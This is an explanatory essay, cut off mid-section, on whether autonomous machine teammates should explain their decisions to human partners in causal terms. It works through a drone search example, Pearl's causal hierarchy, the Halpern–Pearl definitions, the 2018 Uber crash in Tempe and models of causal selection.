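# Causal explanation by machine teammates: should an autonomous system state its reasoning in causal terms to human partners?

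## What a machine teammate is and what it can be asked to explain

An autonomous system is a machine teammate when its work and a human partner's work depend on each other, so that each must adjust to the other. Examples include a drone that searches a hillside while a rescue crew follows and an uncrewed aircraft that flies beside a piloted one. Psychologists and engineers who study such teams disagree about what the machine should tell its partner when the partner asks why it did something, particularly whether the answer should name causes.

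### Tools and teammates

A pilot trusts an autopilot with her life and thinks little of it, but she would probably recoil if her commander replaced her trusted wingman with an autonomous drone for a dangerous mission. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use this contrast to distinguish a tool from a teammate. The autopilot does a fixed job that the pilot can easily check. The wingman has to judge situations that nobody listed in advance, and the pilot has to give up control and trust it to protect her.

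*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) treats mutual dependence as the feature that sets teaming apart from the mere use of a tool. Teaming also involves partial autonomy, in which people set the goal and the system chooses some of the steps. The human partner has no time to supervise every step. Engineers call this arrangement "human on the loop", meaning that the system makes and carries out its own decisions while a person watches and intervenes when necessary. Even watching can be difficult. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which several drones changed their behaviour and explained the changes on screen. They found that 83 percent of the students could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

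It is unclear whether today's systems deserve the word "teammate". *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* sorted the teams in published experiments into clusters and found that in one cluster, and to some extent a second, the AI was hard to tell from a simple tool. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) argues that people will probably not experience a system as a teammate unless they see it as pursuing goals and making decisions, rather than merely producing outputs as a tool does. Calling a system a teammate also doesn't mean the team will perform well. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It seems safest to use the word to describe how the work is arranged, without implying anything about the machine's inner workings or the team's performance.

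### What people rely on when they work together

Two people carrying a table through a doorway are engaged in joint action, which Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) define in *Joint action* as people coordinating their actions in space and time to bring about a change in the world. According to the paper, success depends on the partners' ability to share a representation of the task and its objects, predict each other's actions, and account for the combined effects of those actions in their own plans.

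Two of the experiments they review illustrate these needs. In one, pairs built Lego models, with one person giving instructions and the other assembling. The pairs took longer and made more errors when the instructor could not see the builder's workspace. In the other, people had to keep a circle on top of a moving dot. Some worked alone with two buttons, one to speed the circle up and one to slow it down; others worked in pairs, with one button each. The pairs came to perform as well as the individuals only when a tone marked each button press, which let each partner learn the other's timing. The tone carried no information about the partner's reasons, so some coordination relies on signals about when a partner acts. An advocate of explanation has to show what reasons add to those signals.

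Longer tasks require a shared mental model as well as timing. A shared mental model is team members' common understanding of the task, the roles and how their partners are likely to behave. It can cover the equipment, the procedure, each member's strengths and weaknesses, and who depends on whom for what. Lyons and colleagues cite evidence that human teams perform better when they share such models, and say that teams build them through communication.

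The best-known attempt to turn all this into requirements for machines is *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004). It begins with four conditions for joint activity among people. Participants agree, often tacitly, to work together and to give warning if they mean to drop out. They can predict one another, and can redirect one another as conditions change. They also maintain shared knowledge and assumptions, and repair them when they fail. A machine that met these conditions would also need to show its state to its partners. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already paired this requirement with the ability to redirect the machine. Later writers often shorten the list to three requirements: people must be able to observe, predict and direct the machine.

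These demands conflict. Klein and colleagues point out that a machine which adapts more readily may become harder to predict. It may also mask a problem by compensating for it. When ice builds up on one wing, automation can correct for the uneven lift without telling the crew. They then learn of the problem only when the system nears the limit of what it can correct, and may take over too late or unprepared.

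The same article notes that highly automated airliners often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. As a remedy, Klein and colleagues propose that machines make their targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions obvious. That list covers "what?" and "what next?" fairly fully, but it does not mention causes, so the pilots' "why?" can be read in two ways. Knowing the machine's targets and intentions may be enough to answer it, or a pilot may still need to know what led the machine to adopt them.

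### Trust, and trust in the right amount

Trust replaces supervision when a human partner cannot watch every step a machine takes. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in an uncertain situation that leaves her vulnerable. Trust in this sense differs from reliance, which is behaviour, so an operator may trust a system and still not use it, for instance because switching it on would take too long.

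People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit they could have provided. Lee and See describe both as failures of calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability. They add that good trust is specific to a particular function at a particular moment. Calibrated trust therefore rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A partner might have good reason to trust a drone's steering in fog but very little reason to trust its camera. Overreliance means accepting the system's action or advice when it is wrong.

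The distinction matters for interpreting experiments on explanation. In one reported by Lyons and colleagues, showing people why a route planner recommended re-routing a drone doubled how often they complied. That is an improvement only if people complied more when the planner was right, and the doubled rate alone doesn't show whether they did.

### A drone turns back

To compare explanations, suppose a drone and its human partner are searching four sectors for a missing walker. The drone has searched three of them and has 45 percent of its charge left. A headwind has risen since take-off, so flying now uses more charge. Before each new sector, the drone estimates whether its charge is enough to search that sector and fly back to base with a fixed reserve left. This time the charge falls short, so the drone turns back without searching sector 4. Its partner, who has a ground team waiting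 to follow the drone in, asks why.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe autopilot software that flies a drone back to its launch point when the battery drops below a threshold or the signal fails, unless its operators have set it to land on the nearest prepared pad.

She might be asking why the battery ran down so quickly, which the wind explains. She might instead be asking why the drone decided to turn back. That answer has to include the drone's estimate and the rule it applied, since a drone with a different rule would not have turned back in the same wind. Or she might want to know why the designers made the drone keep so large a reserve when a life may be at stake. Only they can justify that choice. The drone can repeat their justification if somebody has stored it, but it cannot work one out from its sensor readings or flight plan.

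The same sentence can correctly answer one of these questions and wrongly answer another. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang included a scenario in which a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. "I detected a person" would correctly report why the drone changed course, but it would be wrong as a statement about what was on the ground, and a partner who took it that way would send her team on a needless rescue. Lee and See draw a related distinction among the kinds of information on which trust can rest: what the automation does, how it operates, and why its makers developed it, any of which a person can know well while knowing nothing of the others.

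### Causes, contrasts and intentions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions about cause and effect on three levels, which he and Mackenzie illustrate with a firing squad in *The Book of Why*. A court orders an execution, a captain passes on the signal, and two soldiers, A and B, fire; either shot is enough to kill. The lowest level, association, concerns what we can infer from one observation about another. If we see that A fired, we can infer that B fired too, because both obey the same captain. We write this as P(B | A), the probability of B given that we see A. The second level, intervention, concerns what happens if someone makes a change. If A decides to fire without an order, the prisoner dies, but we no longer have grounds to think that B fired, because we can't infer from A's shot that the captain gave the signal. We write this probability as P(B | do(A)) and calculate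 it by cutting the link from the captain to A and leaving the rest of the model alone. The highest level, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened had something been different. If both soldiers fired and the prisoner died, he would still have died had A held his fire, because B's bullet would have killed him. We could not learn this from records of past executions alone, because in every record either everyone acted or no one did, so we also need a model of who responds to whom.

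The drone's partner can ask a question at each of the three levels. At the lowest, she can ask whether drones tend to come home early on windy days. At the middle level, she can ask whether this drone will carry on if she lowers the reserve now. At the highest, she can ask whether it would have searched sector 4 on this flight if the air had been still. Pearl and Mackenzie also put "why?" at the highest level.

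A causal explanation is an answer to "why" that names something that, if it had been different, would have changed the event or decision being explained. The headwind qualifies if the drone would have gone on without it, and a machine can check this by rerunning its decision with the wind removed. This definition is stricter than everyday speech. For example, neither soldier's shot meets it alone, though most people would say that both men killed the prisoner.

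Most real questions include a comparison, whether stated or implied. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that" and cites only what makes the difference between the two. For example, a headwind could explain why a drone turned back rather than searching sector 4, but not why it flew to base rather than landing on a nearer pad. The reason for that might be that only the base has a charger. If the drone guesses the wrong comparison, it will give its partner a true answer that doesn't help her.

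An intention-based explanation states what the agent is trying to do now and next, with or without the causes of that choice. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) introduced the term in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, borrowing from psychology a scheme of intentions that ranges from distant goals to single movements. They suggest that causal explanations help the public and institutions accept AI, while the person who works directly with the machine needs to know its intentions.

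### Four answers to one question

Here are four messages that the drone might send in reply:

1. "Remaining charge 0.5, headwind 0.3, distance to base 0.2."
2. "The headwind; without it I would have gone on."
3. "I am returning to base to recharge, then I will search sector 4."
4. "Alert: search interrupted."

The numbers in the first message are weights, which show how much each input counted towards the decision. The partner can use them to check that the drone considered sensible factors. She would notice at once, for example, if the colour of the landing pad had the largest weight. An engineer could compare the weights across many flights. But they give the partner in the field little information. She cannot tell from a weight of 0.3 whether a lighter wind would have changed the outcome, or from the list when anyone will search sector 4.

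Given a cause, she can test it by measuring the wind, and act on it by waiting for the wind to drop or sending a drone with a larger battery. She is also warned that another drone of the same type may turn back. But she does not learn where the drone is going or whether it will return. The message also does harm if it is false. If the real cause was a failing battery cell, she will wait for calmer air and then launch the same faulty drone.

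The statement of intention is the one she can plan around. She can hold the ground team, get the charger ready, or overrule the drone because a crew on foot could reach sector 4 sooner. She cannot judge from this statement whether the decision was sound, or foresee which other flights the same conditions will cut short.

The bare alert takes the partner almost no time to read, which helps when several drones are in the air. Klein and colleagues include limiting the effort that coordination takes among their ten challenges. They also warn that alarms tied to fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. A well-timed alert still leaves the partner to work out the rest from her map and video feed.

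A designer can combine these. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang built a display that reported an event (mist), the drone's response (flying lower and slower) and the aim of that response (to see better), so it gave both a cause and an aim. But their students could not keep up with several such reports at once, so a designer must still choose what to report first when time is short. Those who favour causal explanation would start with whatever made the difference to the decision, because a partner who knows it can understand the machine, correct it and trust it to the right degree. Those who favour intentions think a person in the middle of a shared task mainly needs to know what the machine is trying to do now and next. Sceptics of both would work on making the machine reliable and its warnings timely, because they think these protect the partner better than any explanation does.

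## The case for explaining in the language of cause and effect

Judea Pearl's wish for machines that explain themselves causally grew out of his criticism of machine learning. In *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) argued that the learning programs of the time found patterns in data but could not tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise. They expected machines with causal models to do better, and to "explain their actions in the native human language of cause and effect". In UCLA Samueli's *Artificial intelligence pioneer's new book examines the science of cause and effect*, an interview about *The Book of Why*, Pearl also said he hoped for robots that could reason about credit and blame, regret, intent and responsibility.

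In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, the interviewer asked Pearl whether it would be obvious when robots had free will. He answered that the first evidence would be robots telling one another what they should have done, such as "You should have passed me the ball" in a game of football. "Should have" implies that the other player could have acted differently, so he thought that robots who talked this way would have a sensation of free will. He also expected them to play better football as a result.

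Pearl's claim about football does not depend on his claim about free will. A player that hears his sentence learns which of its actions to change and what to do instead. Pearl also told the interviewer that people cannot communicate meaningfully with a machine that lacks their intuitions about cause and effect.

### From robots to teammates

William Lawless, a professor of mathematics and psychology at Paine College, applied Pearl's idea to teams. Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019) asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams* whether machines could learn to explain a situation to people by reasoning about its causes. Lawless (2022) then argued in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* that each partner, human or machine, must be able to give the other a causal account, even a flawed one, of what it has done, what state it is in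 and what it plans to do.

Lawless begins with the division of labour. People who dig a ditch together all do the same work, so their efforts add up, but a waiter, a cashier and a cook do different jobs and see different things, and none of them has the whole picture. Lawless holds that people in this position reach good decisions by debating their competing interpretations. He cites the American drone strike in Afghanistan on 29 August 2021, which killed an innocent man and several children. Afterwards, he writes, the Air Force concluded that it should debate such decisions before launching a strike. A machine that only announces its conclusion can't take part in such a debate, because it gives its partner nothing else to examine.

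This is a good argument for giving reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons must be causal. Lawless relies on Pearl, rather than on experiments with teams, for that step.

In *Human–Machine Understanding*, a chapter in *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2021), Deignan (2021), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, argues that a person can trust a machine only if she can predict what it will do with given inputs in every situation where she means to rely on it. He concludes that engineers should describe the machine with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Because such a model can compute the effect of changes, the partner could use it to find out whether a drone would have turned back in a lighter wind, and base her trust on answers like that.

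Deignan assumes that the machine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same action. Even a deterministic machine is hard to predict when its inputs never repeat exactly, as with images from a camera. He also acknowledges that fully describing a machine's dynamics would take far more measurements than engineers usually have, so they must build the model from partial information. A partner who relies on the model will make mistakes wherever the model differs from the machine.

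*Causal Reasoning with Autonomous Systems and Intelligent Machine Applications* (Baldwin and Arata, 2021) brought the subject to military readers in *The Cyber Defense Review*. A talk at the Naval Postgraduate School argued that people in combat need solutions they can explain before they act, and that they therefore have to understand what causes the effects they observe. A commander often cannot wait to see whether the machine's advice turns out well.

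The position rests on four arguments, and they are not equally strong.

### People already explain by causes

People explain events to one another by naming causes, and they understand a message most easily when it has a form they already use. So a machine teammate should also name causes when it explains its reasoning to human partners.

The main support for the first premise is Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy and psychology. Miller found that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning that they address why one thing happened rather than another. People pick one or two causes out of a great many, a step known as causal selection, and their picks are not always the most probable causes. Explanation is also social, in that speakers fit what they say to what they think the listener already knows. Miller added that citing causes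 works better than citing probabilities or statistics, which counts against a drone that replies with a list of weights.

These findings imply that the machine must do more than list true causes. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), also by Miller, discusses a general model in which an explanation is any fact that, if true, would be an actual cause of the event. Under that model, the wind, the battery, the distance to base and the drone's rule might all explain why it came home. The partner wants the one that answers her question. To choose it, the drone needs some estimate of what she already knows, since she may, for example, already be aware of the wind.

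The second premise is weaker than the first. Miller's findings describe how people talk to each other, mostly when they have time to talk, and wording that is natural then may not help someone flying four drones. People explain a flat battery by its causes, but Miller's review also reports that they usually explain a deliberate act by what the agent wanted and believed. The two kinds of explanation overlap, because a goal can be a cause of a decision. Still, the way people explain things supports causal talk about winds and batteries better than causal talk about choices, and those who want machines to state their intentions base their argument on this difference.

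### Knowing what to change

A more practical argument concerns what the partner does next:

1. A partner who wants a different result next time has to change something.
2. Only causal knowledge tells her which change would make a difference.
3. So the machine should give her causal knowledge.

Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate the second premise with a drugstore that lets a program called Charlie set its prices. Charlie finds that past changes in the price of toothpaste were not correlated with sales, and recommends a higher price. A month later, sales of toothpaste, dental floss and cookies have fallen. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors changed theirs, so customers had never had a reason to go elsewhere. The records were accurate, but they included no case in which only this store had raised its price.

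A search team could make the same mistake. Suppose the drone's logs show that afternoon flights end early. The partner might respond by flying in the morning. But if the flights end early because the crew switches to an older battery at midday, a morning flight on that battery would end just as soon. "Afternoon flights end early" is true, but it leads her to change the flight time instead of the battery. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a causal mental model, unlike one built on associations, lets a person predict what will follow from an action nobody has tried.

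The second premise therefore seems right, but the step from it to the conclusion is weak, because the partner may already have the causal knowledge she needs. An experienced operator knows how a headwind affects a battery, so she may need only a wind reading to work out the rest. She can also learn by experiment, for instance by lowering the drone's reserve and seeing whether it flies on. And a cause she can't change, such as the wind, is of little use to her. If she wants sector 4 searched today, it would help her more to hear about the reserve. The argument works best for a partner who is new to the machine, or for a failure that neither has encountered before.

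### Correcting a teammate in one sentence

Pearl's football example suggests that causal language can help a team learn from its mistakes. A team improves only if its members act differently after a mistake, and a system that learns from examples may need a great many new ones before its behaviour changes. A statement such as "You should have passed me the ball" identifies both the mistake and the better action. A team whose members can make and use such statements can therefore correct itself from fewer examples than one that has to retrain.

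How much a teammate learns from a correction depends on that teammate's causal model. If the partner tells the drone, "You should have searched sector 4 first", a drone that stores this as a rule will start with sector 4 tomorrow, even if the wind has reversed. If she adds "because it lies upwind and takes the most charge", a drone that can represent wind, distance and charge could apply the lesson to any hillside. Giving the reason lets the correction carry over to new cases, which is perhaps the best argument for causal language between teammates.

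The correction also has to be true, and counterfactuals are hard to get right. According to the encyclopedia, anyone who imagines an alternative must decide what to hold constant and what to let change. If the footballer had passed, a defender might have moved to cover the receiver, and the complaint would then be mistaken. Finding the moment that deserves a complaint is also hard. Stanford HAI's *Modeling How People Make Causal Judgments* describes a project to build AI that understands causal explanations as people do. In it, the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg considered whether such a system could watch a football match and pick out the events that affected the result, including near misses. "We can't do that yet", he said, though he thought his method could do it in principle.

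Pearl treated counterfactual talk as a sign of something deeper in the machine, but language models have made it a poor sign. Amstat News (2023) printed a conversation in which Pearl and Mackenzie discussed how ChatGPT handled the firing-squad puzzle. ChatGPT correctly explained that the second soldier would have fired anyway, but Pearl cautioned that it had no causal model and would not carry the answer over to an inoculation problem with the same structure. His verdict concerned a 2023 system and may not hold for later ones. Still, a machine can now produce "you should have" without having worked out what would have happened, so its human partner needs another reason to believe it.

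Pearl predicted this saving but cited no comparison between teams that corrected each other this way and teams that retrained.

### Responsibility after a failure

The last argument concerns responsibility for failures. To hold someone responsible for an accident, we need to know what she did that contributed to it and whether she could have prevented it. Both are causal questions. When a machine made the decision, it often holds the only detailed evidence of how it decided. It should therefore be able to give a causal account of what it did.

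Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a self-driving car that honked and then hit a drunken pedestrian. With a causal model, the car's computer could work out what would have happened if the car had not honked. The model might begin with a chain in which alcohol impairs judgement and impaired judgement makes people move erratically. That chain would help the car predict that a drunken pedestrian may react oddly to a horn, and would let an investigator ask the car why it honked.

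Lawless compares systems built by machine learning to a person's well-trained arm. If the arm caused a death, a court would expect the person to explain what it had done. He thinks that someone else must likewise explain what these systems do.

### The crash in Tempe

Lawless's main case is an accident on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

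Lawless and colleagues based their 2019 article on the investigators' preliminary findings. According to those findings, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and called for emergency braking with 1.3 seconds left, but its emergency brakes were out of action. Lawless and colleagues concluded that the car had performed appropriately, and faster than its operator, but "was not programmed to share what it knew". They thought it could have told her almost five seconds before she became aware of the danger.

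The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is less favourable to the car. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Lawless's 2022 article summarises the sequence from NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

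| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar makes the first detection |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | System classifies it as a stationary vehicle and predicts no collision |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | System classifies it as a stationary bicycle and predicts no collision |
| 1.5 | Classification returns to "unknown", still with no collision predicted |
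| 1.2 | System classifies it as a bicycle and a collision as unavoidable; a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Operator begins to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier track, and with it the evidence that something was moving across the road. The system also did not predict a path for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause to avoid reacting to false alarms. By the time the pause began, the situation exceeded the braking system's specifications, and the design ruled out emergency braking that would only soften an impact.

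The car had much less information to share than Lawless and colleagues supposed. It had detected an object, but until 1.2 seconds before impact it predicted that it would not hit it. If the car had told the operator 4.2 seconds before impact, "I am keeping my speed because the stationary vehicle ahead is not in my path," it would have given a correct causal explanation of its own behaviour. But the explanation would have been wrong about the road, and it would have given her a reason to keep looking at her phone.

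A more candid explanation might have been "I keep changing my classification of the object ahead, so I may mispredict its path." Saying this takes six seconds at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, but it would not have been true until the classifications started to switch, 3.8 seconds before impact.

A plain warning could have helped if it came early enough. The operator looked up about one second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, so she took roughly 1.7 seconds to brake after looking up. At that pace, an alarm that made her look up 3.8 seconds before impact would have led her to brake about two seconds before the car reached the woman. An alarm at 1.2 seconds, when the system first predicted a collision, would have led her to brake half a second after impact. The system would have had to warn her based on something earlier and less certain than a predicted collision, such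 as an object it could not classify. That would have caused more false alarms, which Uber's engineers were trying to avoid.

In the preface to their 2021 book, Lawless and colleagues returned to the crash and wrote that the car "should have alerted its teammate" to an object in the road. An alert is the right thing to ask for here, but it is much less than a causal explanation. Lawless attributes the accident to a lack of interdependence between car and operator. The car's display had not prompted her to do anything for almost 20 minutes, and Lawless argues that the car should have recognised her complacency and stopped safely, which also would have required no explanation.

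If the operator had learned from a causal explanation before the trip that the system predicted no path for people outside crosswalks, she would have had good reason to watch the stretches between them. But the NTSB found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash. It found that she was distracted, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen the impact.

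Investigators and engineers made the most use of causal explanation. The outcome might have been different without the discarded tracks, the missing path predictions or the one-second pause, and Uber corrected all three. It also stopped switching off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is good evidence that causal explanations help people know what to change. However, the people who needed to know were the designers, who had months to study the data, while the operator had only seconds.

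The crash also supports part of the argument about responsibility. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its safety drivers from two per car to one, according to Fortune. Drawing up such a list of factors requires causal reasoning. But the list doesn't settle who was to blame, which depends on what each party had a duty to do, and the NTSB does not assign fault. Its account of the final seconds came from recorded data and a camera inside the car. If the car had offered its own explanation, investigators would have had to check it against those same records, so the argument supports good record-keeping more strongly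 than it supports a machine that explains itself.

A warning that explains its cause can be more useful than a bare one when the operator has time to use the explanation, which the operator in Tempe did not. Lawless and colleagues also recount the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was monitoring satellite data for signs of an American missile launch on 26 September 1983. A siren sounded and his screen flashed "Missile launch" five times. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov didn't know this, but he telephoned his duty officer and reported a false alarm. He had time to use an explanation, but the warning he received was prompt, clear and wrong, and it came with no account of what had set it off.

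## How a machine works out a causal explanation

To truthfully report "The headwind; without it I would have gone on", the drone has to work out what it would have done in still air. It needs a model of how the wind, the battery and its own decision depend on one another. It also needs a test for causes and a way to choose among the several causes the test usually finds. Engineers have built all of these for simple systems, though people still have to do much of the work by hand.

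### A small model of the drone

A structural causal model contains two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables, such as the weather over the hillside and the age of the battery, take their values from outside the model. Endogenous variables take theirs from equations, one for each variable. In the drone's case, the outside factors fix whether there is a headwind and whether the battery holds 45 or 55 per cent of its charge after sector 3. Searching sector 4 would use 15 points of charge. Two more equations settle the rest:

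- The trip home, including the reserve, takes 35 points in a headwind and 20 in still air.
- The drone turns back if its charge minus 15 is less than the trip home takes.

| Charge | Wind | Left after searching sector 4 | Trip home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Headwind | 30 | 35 | Turn back |
| 45 | Still | 30 | 20 | Search |
| 55 | Headwind | 40 | 35 | Search |
| 55 | Still | 40 | 20 | Search |

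An intervention overrides the equation for only one variable, as when Pearl's soldier fires without an order. If we set the wind to still, the battery needed for the trip home falls to 20 points and the drone searches sector 4. But if the partner overrules the drone and sends it on, the wind does not drop and the battery does not fill up, because the equations, unlike correlations, run only from cause to effect. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) illustrates this with a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around.

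A factor is a but-for cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. On this flight the drone had 45 per cent charge and faced a headwind. In still air, it would have had 30 points left for a trip that takes 20, so it would have gone on. With 55 per cent charge and the same headwind, it would have had 40 points left for a trip that takes 35, so it would also have gone on. The headwind and the low charge are therefore both but-for causes.

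The drone would also have searched the sector if the reserve had been five points smaller, because the trip home would then have taken 30 points, or if the sector had been small enough to search using 10 points. Even in this toy model, the partner's question "why did you turn back?" has four true answers, and a real drone has many more variables.

### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the event anyway. Suppose the drone had also lost its signal at the same moment, and that a lost signal is enough to make it fly home. It would still have returned without the headwind, because of the lost signal, or with a working signal, because of the headwind and the low charge. The test therefore implies that neither the headwind nor the lost signal caused the return, just as it implies that neither soldier's shot in Pearl's firing squad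 example caused the prisoner's death.

Halpern and Pearl address this by changing something else before applying the test. We imagine that the signal was working, and then ask whether the headwind made a difference. It did, so it counts as a cause. They restrict which changes we may imagine, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. In particular, the headwind must still be enough to bring the drone home when we imagine the signal working. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match alone would have burned the forest down, each match is a cause of the fire.

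Halpern later revised this test. As Chockler and Halpern (2024) explain in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, the revised version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Since the signal failed, we can no longer imagine it working while we test the wind. The headwind alone is therefore no longer a cause, but the headwind and the lost signal together are, because both would have to change for the drone to carry on. Two drones with identical records could therefore answer "was it the wind?" differently if their engineers had used different definitions, and no measurement of the drones would show which definition is right. The definitions agree about ordinary but-for causes, so the choice matters only in cases like this one, but people especially want explanations of failures with several simultaneous faults.

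### What the partner already knows

A true cause does not explain anything to someone who already knows it. Halpern and Pearl therefore define an explanation relative to a particular hearer, whose knowledge they represent as the set of situations she considers possible. In plain words, a statement explains an event to her if it meets four conditions:

1. She takes it as settled that the event happened.
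2. In every situation she considers possible in which the statement is true, what it describes would be a cause of the event.
3. The statement contains nothing superfluous.
4. She does not yet know whether the statement is true.

In a borrowed example, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos fibres lead to cancer.

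The drone's case works the same way. Suppose the partner knows the drone's rule and knows that a lost signal would also bring it home. If she has read the battery gauge but knows nothing about the wind, "There was a headwind" explains the return. If she can feel the wind but hasn't seen the gauge, "I was down to 45 per cent" explains it. If she knows neither, she needs both facts, because for all she knows the battery was at 55 per cent and the signal failed, in which case the wind had nothing to do with the return.

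Now suppose she is certain that the signal was fine and that nothing else could have brought the drone back. She can work out from its return that the charge was low and the wind was up, so by this definition nothing the drone could tell her about wind or charge would be an explanation. If she knows both facts but not the drone's rule, she needs to learn the rule.

The fourth condition is hard for an engineer to meet. The drone could keep a record of the readings it has displayed, but its partner may not have looked at them. The basic definition also omits a requirement that most people would take for granted, that the statement be true. The hearer only has to think it might be. Halpern and Pearl point out that we can add this requirement, and an engineer building a machine teammate should do so.

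### Choosing which cause to mention

If the partner knows neither fact and has time for only one, the drone has to choose between them. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) offer a theory of how people make this choice, known as the counterfactual effect size model. According to this model, people imagine other ways the situation could have unfolded, favouring possibilities that are likely in general and not too different from what happened. They then judge how strongly each factor is correlated with the outcome across the imagined cases. The stronger the correlation, the more readily they call that factor the cause.

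The theory explains why we say that lightning caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen in the air. Oxygen is present in nearly every case we can imagine, and in most of them nothing burns. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, had earlier proposed that people look for "portable" causes, which would lead to the same effect in other circumstances. A scientist would need many observations to measure such an effect, but people readily judge the cause of something they have seen once. Quillien suggested that the imagined cases supply the missing observations.

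The drone can make a similar calculation. Suppose that headwinds occur on 10 per cent of flights and the low battery on 50 per cent, independently of each other. The drone turns back only when both occur, which is on 5 per cent of flights. It turns back on half of all flights with a headwind, but on only a tenth of those with a low battery. The correlation between a factor and the return is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

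- Headwind: (0.05 − 0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.218) ≈ 0.69
- Low battery: (0.05 − 0.50 × 0.05) ÷ (0.50 × 0.218) ≈ 0.23

So the drone names the headwind. This is a simplified form of the model, because it samples imagined flights only by how common they are. Quillien and Lucas reject that as an account of human thinking, since people who wonder about a particular flight imagine alternatives close to what happened on it. We could allow for this by keeping each factor at its actual value in half of the imagined flights and sampling it again in the rest. The correlations then become about 0.76 for the headwind and 0.48 for the battery, so the drone still names the headwind, but by a smaller margin.

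The result depends heavily on the background frequencies. If the same drone worked on a coast where headwinds occurred on 90 per cent of flights, the simple calculation would give 0.30 for the headwind and 0.90 for the battery. The drone would then name the battery as the main cause, even though it had made the decision in the same way and under the same conditions. A person might do the same, but if an engineer estimates the frequencies from a calm summer, the drone will give odd explanations in winter.

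A more serious problem is that the model is designed to predict which cause people would name, and the partner may not be able to change that cause. Here it picks the wind, which the partner cannot change, over the battery.

The theory is also still being tested. Quillien and Lucas found that it matched people's judgements better than its rivals did in four new experiments. In their running example, which has the same structure as the drone's rule, a player wins only by drawing a coloured ball from each of two boxes, one of which contains fewer coloured balls. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) put people in a more realistic situation, where causes produced their effects only some of the time and some causes were more remote than others. A new model did as well as the leading ones, but all of them fell short in some respect.

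### Tracing what an action leads to

We could write down the drone's equations because we invented its rule. Engineers often train a machine by reinforcement learning instead of writing its rule themselves. The machine tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy, which assigns an action to each state it might be in. In the model-free form, the machine learns a policy but no model of how its actions affect the world, so it has nothing from which to compute a counterfactual.

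Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, supply the missing model. Their "action influence model" is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action, so one variable affects another only when the machine takes that action. The method works as follows:

1. A designer draws the graph, deciding which variables affect which others and under which actions.
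2. While the machine trains, a program records each state, action, reward and next state, and uses regression to fit the equations to these records.
3. When someone asks "Why did you do A?", the program follows the arrows from A to the rewards. To keep the answer short, it reports the immediate effect of A and the variables just before the reward, and skips the steps in between.
4. When someone asks "Why not B?", the program works out the conditions under which B would have been the right choice. It traces the chain from B as well, and reports where the two differ.

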